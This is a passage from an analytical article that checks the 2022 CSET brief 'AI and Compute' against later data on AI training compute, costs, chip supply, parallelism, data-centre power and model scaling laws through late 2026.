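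Epoch AI also simulated 10,000 possible paths for compute, drawing the growth rates and the date of the slowdown at random. The median for the largest training run was 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 5 × 10^28 in 2030. Epoch AI called these projections rather than predictions, since they only extend past trends. The 2025 figure was too low. Epoch AI later estimated that Gemini Ultra reached it at the end of 2023 and that Grok 4 used about six times as much in July 2025. The 3.4-month trendline was too high by a much larger factor, at about a thousand times Grok 4's compute by July 2025.

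### Forecasts in dollars

Ben Cottier's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (Epoch AI, 2023) was the most detailed reply to Lohn and Musser. Cottier estimated the cost of the final training run for 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 by dividing each system's compute by the amount a dollar of hardware would deliver over two years of use at 35 percent utilisation. Costs grew 3.1-fold a year across all the systems, but only about 1.6-fold a year across the 25 large-scale ones.

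Cottier then asked when a training run would cost $233 billion, or 1 percent of US GDP in 2021, a ceiling taken from an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra. The most expensive run in the data, for Google's 2022 language model Minerva, cost $3.27 million. If costs grew 3.1-fold a year from there, they would reach the ceiling in 2032. At the slower large-scale rate, they would reach it in 2047. Cottier's best guess was 2040, with a 90 percent interval from 2033 to 2062. It assumed a cost of $380 million in 2025 and growth at the slower rate after that.

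In an appendix, Cottier compared this work with the CSET brief and traced most of the disagreement to the growth rate. In Lohn and Musser's projection, costs grew about tenfold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware, roughly twice as fast on a logarithmic scale as Cottier's historical trend. A 100,000-fold rise in costs, which they projected by 2027, would take until 2032 at Cottier's rate for all systems, or until 2043 at his rate for large-scale systems. Cottier agreed that spending could not grow so fast for decades, but thought that levelling off in 2027 would have very different implications for AI governance than levelling off in 2043.

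Cottier also objected to the starting cost of $450 million, and was 70 percent confident that the most expensive training run of 2021 had cost less than a tenth of that. The objection is a little unfair to Lohn and Musser, who had priced a hypothetical model on the trendline and noted that real models had fallen below it. However, they did base their projected dates on the hypothetical model.

Cottier criticized the CSET brief but also used it in the forecast. Cottier chose a growth rate below the historical one, citing among other reasons Lohn and Musser's argument that a training run costing as much as US GDP was implausible. So far this adjustment has made the forecast less accurate. According to Epoch AI, training costs have since grown 3.5-fold a year, close to Cottier's unadjusted trend and more than twice the rate in Cottier's best guess. An argument that growth must end eventually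 is poor evidence that it will slow in the next few years, when costs are still thousands of times below the ceiling.

Lennart Heim, who had worked on the dataset with Sevilla, started from an estimated $9 million for PaLM, another Google language model of 2022, and projected that one run would cost more than US GDP in the mid-2030s, which implies growth of about threefold a year. Heim did not expect this to happen. Interviewed for *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024), Heim said that for a run costing even 1 percent of GDP, "the capabilities need to be quite good". The ceiling then depends on what a model can earn or do, whereas Lohn and Musser had compared costs with those of past science projects.

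Sevilla told Meyer that the trend had held since 2022, with compute growing fourfold a year and hardware efficiency 1.3-fold, so costs roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI's median projection at the time was that a single training run would cost $140 billion by 2030, though Sevilla called this "a naive extrapolation".

Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a defence policy think tank, reviewed most of these forecasts and made another. Scharre assumed compute doubled every 7.0 months and chip performance per dollar every 25.2 months, so costs doubled every 9.7 months. The projected cost of a training run rose from $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022 to $3.6 billion in 2027, $50 billion in 2030 and $8 trillion in 2036. Scharre put the limit on private companies' spending in the tens of billions of dollars a year, which the projection reaches in the late 2020s. By then, a training run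 would use about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4.

The same basic argument led to different advice for policymakers. Lohn and Musser presented the limit on spending as a reason to expect less from compute. Scharre used a similar limit to show how much compute could still grow before anyone reached it, and advised governments to prepare for much more powerful systems.

Scharre also doubted that costs would double at a steady rate until they reached a limit. In an alternative projection, the doubling time lengthens by 1.5 months every year. A training run would then cost $1 billion in 2027, $10 billion in 2033 and $100 billion only in 2041. Scharre chose the 1.5 months arbitrarily, so the dates have little value as predictions, but they show how much a gradual slowdown can delay these costs.

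Other forecasters expected growth to slow sooner. A notebook on the forecasting site Metaculus called the growth in AI compute clearly unsustainable, and the site's median forecast was for only about tenfold growth between 2026 and 2031, or a doubling every 18 months. The European economic think tank Bruegel (2024) expected that training costs could reach billions of dollars by 2030. *The tension between AI and productivity*, a related article in World Commerce Review, gives a steeper extrapolation. If costs rose 2.4- to 2.6-fold a year, a training run would cost $60 billion by 2030 and nearly $6 trillion by 2035, a figure the article dismisses as implausible. CSET made the same argument, but its extrapolation reached an absurd cost nine years earlier, in 2026.

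### The growth rate in late 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute had grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. Training costs had grown 3.5-fold a year. The two rates are consistent because chip performance per dollar had improved by 49 percent a year, and 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4.

A worked example shows what this growth does to the dates in the CSET brief. Start with GPT-3 in the middle of 2020, at the $4.6 million that Lohn and Musser considered the more accurate estimate, and let costs grow 3.5-fold a year. The time to reach a cost L is

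t = ln(L / $4.6 million) / ln(3.5) years

If the economy grows 3 percent a year, as Lohn and Musser assume, 1 percent of US GDP will be about $280 billion in 2029. That is 61,000 times the cost of GPT-3. In this example, training costs take 8.8 years to grow that much, so they reach 1 percent of GDP in spring 2029. They take 12.6 years to reach the whole of GDP, which will be about $31.5 trillion at the start of 2033, or 6.8 million times the cost of GPT-3. The example also gives a cost of $56 million for the middle of 2022, close to the $50 million estimate Scharre used for GPT-4.

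If the calculation started from Lohn and Musser's lower figure for GPT-3, $1.65 million, both dates would come ten months later. If growth were threefold a year instead of 3.5-fold, the 1 percent date would come a little over a year later, in the middle of 2030, and the GDP date almost two years later, in late 2034.

The table sets this example beside the earlier forecasts. An asterisk marks a date calculated here from the forecaster's own inputs.

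| Projection | Yearly growth in cost | Starting point | 1% of US GDP | All of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser, constant prices | 11.5-fold | $457 million, end of 2021 | mid-2024* | June 2026 |
| Cottier, historical trend | 3.1-fold | $3.27 million, mid-2022 | 2032 | about 2036* |
| Cottier, best guess | 1.6-fold | $380 million, 2025 | 2040 | about 2050* |
| Scharre, steady growth | 2.4-fold | $50 million, 2022 | late 2031* | 2037* |
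| GPT-3 at Epoch AI's 2026 rate | 3.5-fold | $4.6 million, mid-2020 | 2029* | 2033* |

The starting costs in the table differ by a factor of more than 100, but the dates are mostly ordered by growth rate. The example based on the most recent growth rate gives earlier dates than any other except Lohn and Musser's, so the forecasters who corrected them mostly set the date too late. A training run costing all of US GDP would still be absurd in 2033, so the trend still has to end before then. But it has already lasted well past the brief's deadline, at a growth rate that Lohn and Musser did not consider.

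A spending ceiling of 1 percent of GDP leaves only a few more years of growth. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay on the same question, reaches a similar date from funding limits, concluding that investors cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success.

The estimate of fivefold annual growth is less reliable for the last year or so than for the early 2020s, because companies now disclose much less. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was still Grok 4's, from a year earlier. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the record grew about 1,600-fold in just over five years, doubling every 5.8 months. If it had then kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. A run that large may exist undisclosed, but Anthropic stated in December 2026 that public estimates of its training compute had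 typically been too high, so growth may also have slowed.

There are signs that the present rate cannot continue for long, however much developers are willing to pay. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to build the computing capacity. OpenAI's stock of compute had been growing 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer building times would move that date to about 2035. The delay applies to a company's whole stock of chips, and a single training run can grow faster than the stock for a time by using a larger share of it. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of the new chips doubles every year.

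## The report's other two limits: chip supply and coordinating many chips

The cost projection in "AI and Compute" assumes that anyone with enough money can rent as many chips as they want. Lohn and Musser then drop that assumption and argue that continuing the 3.4-month trend would soon require more chips than the world had, regardless of budget. They were writing during a shortage that had pushed graphics cards to two or three times their retail price, held up car production and delayed iPhones.

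### Counting the world's accelerators

Lohn and Musser had no direct count of the accelerators in data centres, so they built one from market reports:

123 million GPUs shipped in the second quarter of 2021 × Nvidia's 15.23 percent share × 4 quarters ≈ 75 million a year

75 million × 37 percent going to data centres ≈ 28 million

28 million ÷ Nvidia's 80 percent share of AI chips in data centres ≈ 35 million

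They assumed that a chip lasts three years, which gives a stock of 105 million. For the speed of each chip they used 163 teraFLOPS. Nvidia had measured this on 3,072 A100s working on a trillion-parameter model, and it is 52 percent of the A100's advertised peak. The largest conceivable training run would occupy every one of these chips for its whole working life:

105 million × 0.163 petaFLOPS × 1,095 days ≈ 1.9 × 10^10 petaFLOPS-days

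The trendline is at about a million petaFLOPS-days at the end of 2021. It reaches this total after a little over 14 doublings, in December 2025. The run would have had to start at the end of 2022 and use every data-centre accelerator.

The weakest step is the 37 percent, which is the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from data centres. Lohn and Musser used it as a share of units, though they noted that this probably gave too many chips because data-centre processors cost more. The difference is large. Suppose a data-centre chip sells for 20 times as much as a PC chip. If data centres bring in 37 percent of revenue, their share of units is

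0.37 / (0.37 + 0.63 × 20) ≈ 2.9 percent

That would be about 2 million chips a year instead of 28 million.

The 123 million figure also counts the wrong chips. It comes from Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the PC graphics market. According to GfxSpeak's *Q2 GPU shipments soar year-to-year*, it covers the graphics processors in desktops, notebooks and workstations, including those built into ordinary PC processors. Lohn and Musser therefore assigned 37 percent of Nvidia's PC chips to data centres.

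Published counts of data-centre chips are far lower than the brief's 35 million. Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to a TechInsights study described in Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia GPU shipments totaled 3.76m in 2023*. That was 42 percent more than in 2022, which puts the 2022 figure at about 2.65 million. Fewer still were suited to training large models. Epoch AI estimates that A100s sold for $10,000 to $15,000 each, and Nvidia earned $11.3 billion from data-centre computing products in the year to January 2023. If all of that had come from A100s, Nvidia would have sold between 750,000 and 1.1 million of them. The brief's figure was therefore at least 13 times too high, and perhaps more than 30 times.

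An error of this size hardly damages the argument. Lohn and Musser calculated that if they had missed nine-tenths of the chips, the date would move only to December 2026, because a tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings. They had counted too many, so the correction makes the date earlier. With 2.7 million new chips a year, the trendline exceeds the supply in late 2024.

That calculation still holds production flat, but production grew very fast. It is often measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from late 2022 with a peak 16-bit speed of about 990 teraFLOPS. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At 52 percent of peak, these could perform about 10 million petaFLOPS, compared with 17 million petaFLOPS for Lohn and Musser's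 hypothetical stock of A100s. Lohn and Musser assumed far too many chips but left out that chips would become several times faster, and by the end of 2025 these two errors had nearly cancelled out.

But most of the actual chips arrived late in the period. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, all the AI chips in the world could have done about 3 × 10^9 petaFLOPS-days of training between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, a sixth of what the brief allowed. The trendline passes the actual total in about August 2024, 16 months before Lohn and Musser's date. Their supply limit was sound, and they set it higher than they needed to.

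It was also far from the training runs developers were doing. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days. All the world's AI chips together could have done that in a day or two.

### Splitting one model across many chips

Lohn and Musser's third limit is the difficulty of coordinating many chips once a developer has them. They called traffic between processors "arguably the main impediment" to larger models, and cited doubts that developers could split transformers across many more chips than they already used.

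The difficulty starts with memory. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes how Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model with 530 billion parameters, the largest language model of its kind at the time. During training, each parameter takes up 20 bytes: 6 for the parameter itself, stored as a 2-byte and a 4-byte copy, 6 for its gradient (the direction and size of the next adjustment), and 8 for running averages that steady the adjustments. The whole model therefore needs 10.6 terabytes, which fills 133 A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each before any training data is processed.

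Developers have three ways to divide the work, and each creates a different kind of traffic.

In data parallelism, every worker holds a full copy of the model and processes its own slice of the examples. After each step, the workers add up their gradients so that all the copies change in the same way. The amount of data they exchange grows with the number of parameters. At 2 bytes each, the gradients of a 530-billion-parameter model come to about a terabyte per step. The number of copies is also limited, because each new copy needs examples to work on, and a model learns less well if a single step averages over too many examples.

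Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. The first server computes the first few layers and passes its results, called activations, to the next server, like an assembly line. Only the results at each boundary have to travel, about 84 megabytes for each sequence of text in this model, so the traffic is the lightest of the three. But the line stands partly idle while it fills at the start of each step and empties at the end. If a step sends m batches through p stages, the share of time in which the stages are busy is

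m / (m + p − 1)

In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single layer. Each multiplies its own part of the layer's table of parameters, and the chips must combine their partial results before the next layer can begin. This happens in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, and creates the heaviest traffic. Smith and colleagues therefore kept tensor parallelism inside one server, where eight GPUs had much faster connections to each other than to the rest of the machine.

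Megatron-Turing NLG used tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. The eight GPUs in a server shared the work of each layer, and each of 35 servers held three of the model's 105 layers, so one copy of the model occupied 8 × 35 = 280 GPUs. Data parallelism then ran several of these copies at once.

Lohn and Musser use this model as their example, but they report eight copies of 280 GPUs and a total of 4,480, when eight copies make 2,240. The larger figure is the GPU count of the whole Selene supercomputer, which had 560 servers of eight GPUs each. Their source, Nvidia's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, a blog post with the same title as the later paper, gives speeds for 280, 350 and 420 of those servers. The smallest configuration has 2,240 GPUs, enough for eight copies. The training run probably used twelve copies, since the abstract of a talk at the @Scale conference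 mentions "over 3,000 A100 GPUs".

The same speeds show how much coordination slowed the chips. Each step processed 1,920 sequences of text, divided among the copies. The figures in the fifth column come from the pipeline formula with 35 stages, assuming that sequences go through one at a time.

| Servers | GPUs | Copies | Sequences per copy | Pipeline busy | Measured speed per GPU | Time per step |
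|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 2,240 | 8 | 240 | 88% | 126 teraFLOPS | 60.1 s |
| 350 | 2,800 | 10 | 192 | 85% | 121 teraFLOPS | 50.2 s |
| 420 | 3,360 | 12 | 160 | 82% | 113 teraFLOPS | 44.4 s |
| 560 (all of Selene) | 4,480 | 16 | 120 | 78% | not reported | not reported |

Using 50 percent more GPUs made training 35 percent faster. Each GPU lost 10 percent of its speed, a little over half of it because of idle time in the pipeline. That loss is tolerable, but it gets much worse as more GPUs are added. With 96 copies on 26,880 GPUs, each copy would have only 20 sequences per step, and the pipeline would be busy 37 percent of the time. Lohn and Musser described a real problem, and a developer who simply bought ten times as many A100s in 2022 would have run into it.

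Nvidia's post also contains a number that Lohn and Musser overlooked. They wrote that it was impossible to infer how much compute the model had used, because its developers hadn't reported the training time. But the post gives the amount of text, 270 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that is enough for OpenAI's method of counting operations, with one multiply-add per parameter for each token:

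2 × 3 × 530 billion × 270 billion ≈ 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP ≈ 9,900 petaFLOPS-days

That is 2.7 times as much as GPT-3 had used 17 months earlier, or a doubling about every 12 months. Lohn and Musser suspected that the trend had already slowed, but they relied on the hypothetical trillion-parameter model, which was a year behind the trendline. The real model was about 20 months behind and would have been better evidence.

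### How developers got past the coordination limit

For models much larger than GPT-3, Lohn and Musser considered coordinating chips a more pressing problem than getting enough of them. They calculated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters would take 83,000 GPUs running for a year, or 4.9 million petaFLOPS-days at 163 teraFLOPS per GPU. That was only 0.2 percent of the number of accelerators they thought data centres bought annually.

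Grok 4 used more than this three and a half years later. To finish such a run in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation, a developer would need about 150,000 H100s working on one model, roughly 40 times the number of chips used for Megatron-Turing NLG. Even a year-long run would need about 40,000. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied about 500 systems and found that the number of chips in the leading ones rose 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. By March 2025 the largest had grown to this scale, with 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus in Memphis.

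Part of the explanation is that compute also grew through faster chips and longer training runs, neither of which increases the number of processors that have to be coordinated. The speed of each chip in these leading machines rose 1.6-fold a year, and the largest training runs lasted 1.4 times longer each year. Together, these two changes contributed more to the growth than the extra chips did.

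Newer hardware also reduced how much a model had to be split across chips. The H200, a 2024 upgrade of the H100, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 76 of them can hold a model that needed 133 A100s. Nvidia sells most of its next generation, Blackwell, in racks that link 72 GPUs, while the A100 servers linked eight. Developers can therefore spread each layer over more chips while keeping the traffic on fast connections, and use a shorter pipeline that spends less time idle.

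Lohn and Musser had recommended training more people to solve these problems, and people did solve them, at least up to this scale. Solving them kept compute growing, though the brief had cited their difficulty as a reason to expect that growth to fade.

### Chip supply since 2022

The limit on chip supply has alternately eased and tightened. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 created demand for Nvidia's new H100. Growth has since fallen to 2.5-fold a year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding China.

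A single company can use only a fraction of this. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates was 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and much else. Epoch AI calls these shares tentative because Google and Meta do not disclose how much of their hardware goes to their laboratories.

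So the leading developers could grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20 percent of the total and kept quadrupling while the total tripled, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production. For them to keep quadrupling, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from a level already near $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

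The same reasoning gives a rough date for when chip supply could limit the largest training runs. A run that took a tenth of the world's chips for 100 days would use ten days of world capacity, five to ten times Grok 4's share. If training runs grow fivefold a year and the stock of chips threefold, runs would reach that share between 2028 and 2030. A developer might devote more than a tenth of the world's chips to one model, but it would have to take them from its paying customers or its own research. Supply already shows signs of strain, as the price of an hour on a GPU rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, the kind of increase Lohn and Musser warned of.

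### Power

Electricity supply would have stopped the 3.4-month trend earlier than any of the three limits listed in "AI and Compute". Lohn and Musser leave it off that list and discuss electricity in an endnote, as a source of carbon emissions. They point out that matching GPT-3's emissions would take far fewer passengers than flew between San Francisco and New York in 2020.

Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site could run about 670,000 H100s, which would complete 26 million petaFLOPS-days in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation. The trendline reaches a training run of this size in May 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, the first AI supercomputers to need even a tenth of a gigawatt appeared in 2024. A developer could have spread the run over several sites or many more months, but compute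 on the trendline doubles every 3.4 months, so neither would have delayed the limit for long.

On the slower trend that developers actually followed, power has become a serious constraint more gradually. Pilz and colleagues extended the growth rates of 2019 to 2025 to the end of the decade:

| Leading AI supercomputer | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
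| March 2025 (Colossus) | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2027, projected | 500,000 | 1 million | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| June 2028, projected | 800,000 | 3 million | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| June 2030, projected | 2 million | 20 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

They judged the chip supply feasible, since 2 million chips would be between 1 and 27 percent of a year's production by then. The range is wide because future chip output is so uncertain. They thought the cost was compatible with what companies had already announced, even with another $90 billion for the buildings. The 9 gigawatts of power worried them most, because that is the output of nine nuclear reactors and no existing industrial site uses close to that much. They concluded that power would probably be the main constraint.

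So far the largest sites have exceeded this projection. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware alone in November 2026, so it passed the gigawatt projected for June 2027 more than half a year early. Colossus 2, also in Memphis, had slightly less power but more computing capacity, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Neither trend shows a shortage of electricity slowing the leaders down yet.

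Colossus 2 could train a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, about ten times Grok 4's compute. If the largest training run had kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached roughly 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. A single site can still handle a training run that size, but only if the site is the largest in the world and is used for little else for almost three months.

The plans for 2028 suggest slower growth. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts by the second quarter of that year, which would double the record over about 16 months. Epoch AI lists only projects already under construction, so a larger site could still appear. But a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so little time remains to start one that would be ready by then.

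Power is now a tighter limit for a single site than chip supply or coordination, the two physical limits that Lohn and Musser chose. This is less clear for a whole company, which can put its chips wherever it finds electricity, and chips were also scarce in 2026. Developers can also split one training run between sites. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were reportedly trained this way, and Pilz and colleagues expect the practice to spread as power gets harder to secure. Splitting a run eases the power shortage but makes coordination harder, because the copies of the model still have to add up their gradients. For a model the size of Megatron-Turing NLG, that means combining about a terabyte at every step over the cables between data centres, rather than those inside one.

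## What training runs and AI companies spent after 2022

"AI and Compute" also forecasts the cost of training two models. GPT-4 did not yet exist, so Lohn and Musser defined it as a model 100 times larger than GPT-3, with 17.5 trillion parameters. They calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 7,600 GPUs running for a year, and would cost about $200 million. They put the cost of training a model with 100 trillion parameters at over $2 billion.

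Both figures come from the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published at OpenAI in 2020. Kaplan's group had trained many small language models and worked out which model size made the best use of a given amount of compute. With compute C in petaFLOPS-days, the best number of parameters was

N = 1.3 × 10^9 × C^0.73

Solving for C gives the least compute that a model of a given size needs:

C = (N / 1.3 × 10^9)^1.37

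For 17.5 trillion parameters this comes to about 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, and for 100 trillion to about 4.9 million.

Under this rule, a model with ten times more parameters needs only 23 times more compute. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training data, so the data grows 2.3-fold. The 17.5-trillion-parameter model would have trained on about 370 billion tokens, not much more than the 300 billion OpenAI used for GPT-3.

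The formula gives only the minimum compute needed. For GPT-3, that minimum is about 825 petaFLOPS-days, but OpenAI used 3,640. If OpenAI had exceeded the minimum by the same factor for a 17.5-trillion-parameter model, the run would have taken 2 million petaFLOPS-days and cost about $900 million at the brief's prices.

### What GPT-4 actually took

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months after the brief came out, and released it in March 2023. The company has never disclosed how much compute it used, but *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 243,000 petaFLOPS-days. By that estimate, the forecast was too high by a factor of 1.9, which is close for a model that outsiders knew little about. The 3.4-month trendline had reached about 5 million petaFLOPS-days by August 2022, roughly 20 times what GPT-4 used.

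Estimates of the cost vary more, mainly because they count different things. Cottier and colleagues put the final run at $40 million, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost while in use. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2024 estimated $78 million from cloud rental prices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

| What the figure counts | Cost of GPT-4 |
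|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser's forecast: 450,000 petaFLOPS-days at 2021 TPU prices | about $200 million |
| The same prices applied to 243,000 petaFLOPS-days | $111 million |
| Final run at cloud prices (*AI Index*) | $78 million |
| Final run, amortised hardware and energy (Cottier and colleagues) | $40 million |
| Hardware for all of GPT-4's development, amortised (Cottier and colleagues) | $90 million |
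| Buying the hardware for the final run outright (Cottier and colleagues) | $800 million |

Altman's remark fits the $90 million estimate, which includes experiments and failed attempts. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of development costs, and researchers' pay made up most of the rest. If GPT-4 falls in that range, it cost between $140 million and $190 million to develop.

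The $200 million forecast is 2.6 times the *AI Index* figure, whose method is closest to the forecast's. Most of the gap comes from overestimating the compute, and the rest comes from the price.

### Chinchilla and the size of the model

The forecast was wrong about model size. In March 2022, two months after the brief, DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. For the compute budgets they studied, the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

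Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of their disagreement with the 2020 law to how the size of parameter adjustments changes during training. Developers make these adjustments smaller as a run goes on, and the last, smallest ones improve the model noticeably. Kaplan's group had planned every run for the same length and used measurements taken partway through, before the adjustments had shrunk, as the results of shorter training. This made short training look worse than it was and led the group to recommend increasing model size much faster than training data.

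DeepMind tested the new rule. It had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. With roughly the same compute, it trained Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60 percent for Gopher.

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so at 20 tokens per parameter the compute is

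C = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N² FLOP

Ten times more parameters now need 100 times more compute instead of 23. The two rules differ little for small models and enormously for the ones in the brief:

| | 17.5 trillion parameters | 100 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the brief | 450,000 petaFLOPS-days | 4.9 million petaFLOPS-days |
| Cost in the brief | about $200 million | over $2 billion |
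| Tokens at 20 per parameter | 350 trillion | 2,000 trillion |
| Compute at 20 tokens per parameter | 425 million petaFLOPS-days | 14 billion petaFLOPS-days |
| Cost at the brief's prices | $194 billion | $6.3 trillion |

By the Chinchilla rule, the model that Lohn and Musser called GPT-4 would have needed nearly 1,000 times the compute they assigned to it. The 100-trillion-parameter model would have needed more than four times the compute that all the world's AI chips could have supplied between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025.

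A developer with 450,000 petaFLOPS-days of compute would instead do best with a model of about 570 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens. OpenAI seems to have taken roughly this approach with GPT-4. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the model had about 1.8 trillion parameters, a tenth of the size in the forecast, and had trained on about 13 trillion tokens. It used only about 280 billion of its parameters to process each token. Those numbers give 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Berg and Ho's estimate, though that estimate may rest on the same leak.

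Lohn and Musser assumed a model ten times too large, but Kaplan's scaling law, which they used, gave far too little compute for a model of that size, so the two errors offset each other. They could not have known about the second error in January 2022, and Kaplan himself had commented on the brief. The errors did not affect their main projection because it extrapolated compute directly, without assuming a parameter count.

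No one is known to have trained a 100-trillion-parameter language model of the kind "AI and Compute" described, but xAI used slightly more than the forecast amount of compute to train Grok 4 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million, less than a quarter of the cost given in the brief.

### The costliest runs at the four dates

The table lists the projected cost of a training run at each of the brief's four dates alongside the most expensive known run from that time. The last column shows what the developer or its cloud provider would have had to pay for the chips and servers.

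| Date | Projected cost of a run | Costliest known run | Estimated cost | Projection too high by | Hardware bought outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion (National Ignition Facility) | GPT-4 | $40 million | 90 times | $800 million |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion (Higgs boson search) | GPT-4 | $40 million | 330 times | $800 million |
| October 2024 | $450 billion (the brief's figure for Apollo) | GPT-4.5 | about $390 million | 1,150 times | $1.4 to $3.5 billion |
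| June 2026 | about $26 trillion (US GDP) | Grok 4 | $490 million | 53,000 times | about $7 billion |

The estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September 2024, combines three uncertain numbers. Epoch AI gives ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 an hour for each chip. The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

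The run would have cost $130 million if all three numbers were at the low end and $1.2 billion if all three were at the high end. The hardware range in the table uses the price of xAI's Colossus, about $35,000 per chip.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 from chip rental rates and from the depreciation of purchased chips, and both methods gave $490 million. But both estimates use the same figure of 246 million H100-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from vague public statements by xAI. If the run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, each chip must have averaged 565 teraFLOPS, or 57 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, which is high for a run of this size. At 40 percent, the same compute would have taken about 350 million H100-hours and cost around $700 million.

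For models from before 2024, the ranking by training cost depends on how the cost is estimated. Cottier and colleagues put Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million, below GPT-4, even though Google used more than twice as much compute to train it. Their estimate is lower because Google makes its own TPUs and does not pay another company's profit margin. The *AI Index* used cloud prices and put Gemini Ultra at $191 million, more than twice its figure for GPT-4.

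None of these uncertainties is nearly large enough to close the gap with the trendline. A secret training run wouldn't nearly close it either, because a single run cannot cost more than its developer spends on all compute. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, 1/66 of the trendline's $450 billion. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that it expects to spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The trendline passed $25 trillion, 500 times that amount, in June.

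The last column supports a different conclusion about the earliest date. Researchers use the National Ignition Facility for many experiments, so its price is more comparable with that of a supercomputer than with that of one training run. GPT-4's hardware cost a little under a quarter as much as the facility, and Colossus cost twice as much. By this measure, developers reached the brief's first benchmark about two years late.

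Forecasts made from the slower historical trend did much better. Cottier and colleagues found that costs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected that the first billion-dollar run would come at the start of 2027. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the record cost of a training run grew a little faster, by about 2.9-fold a year. No known run since Grok 4 has cost more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts the record in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4, after inflation.

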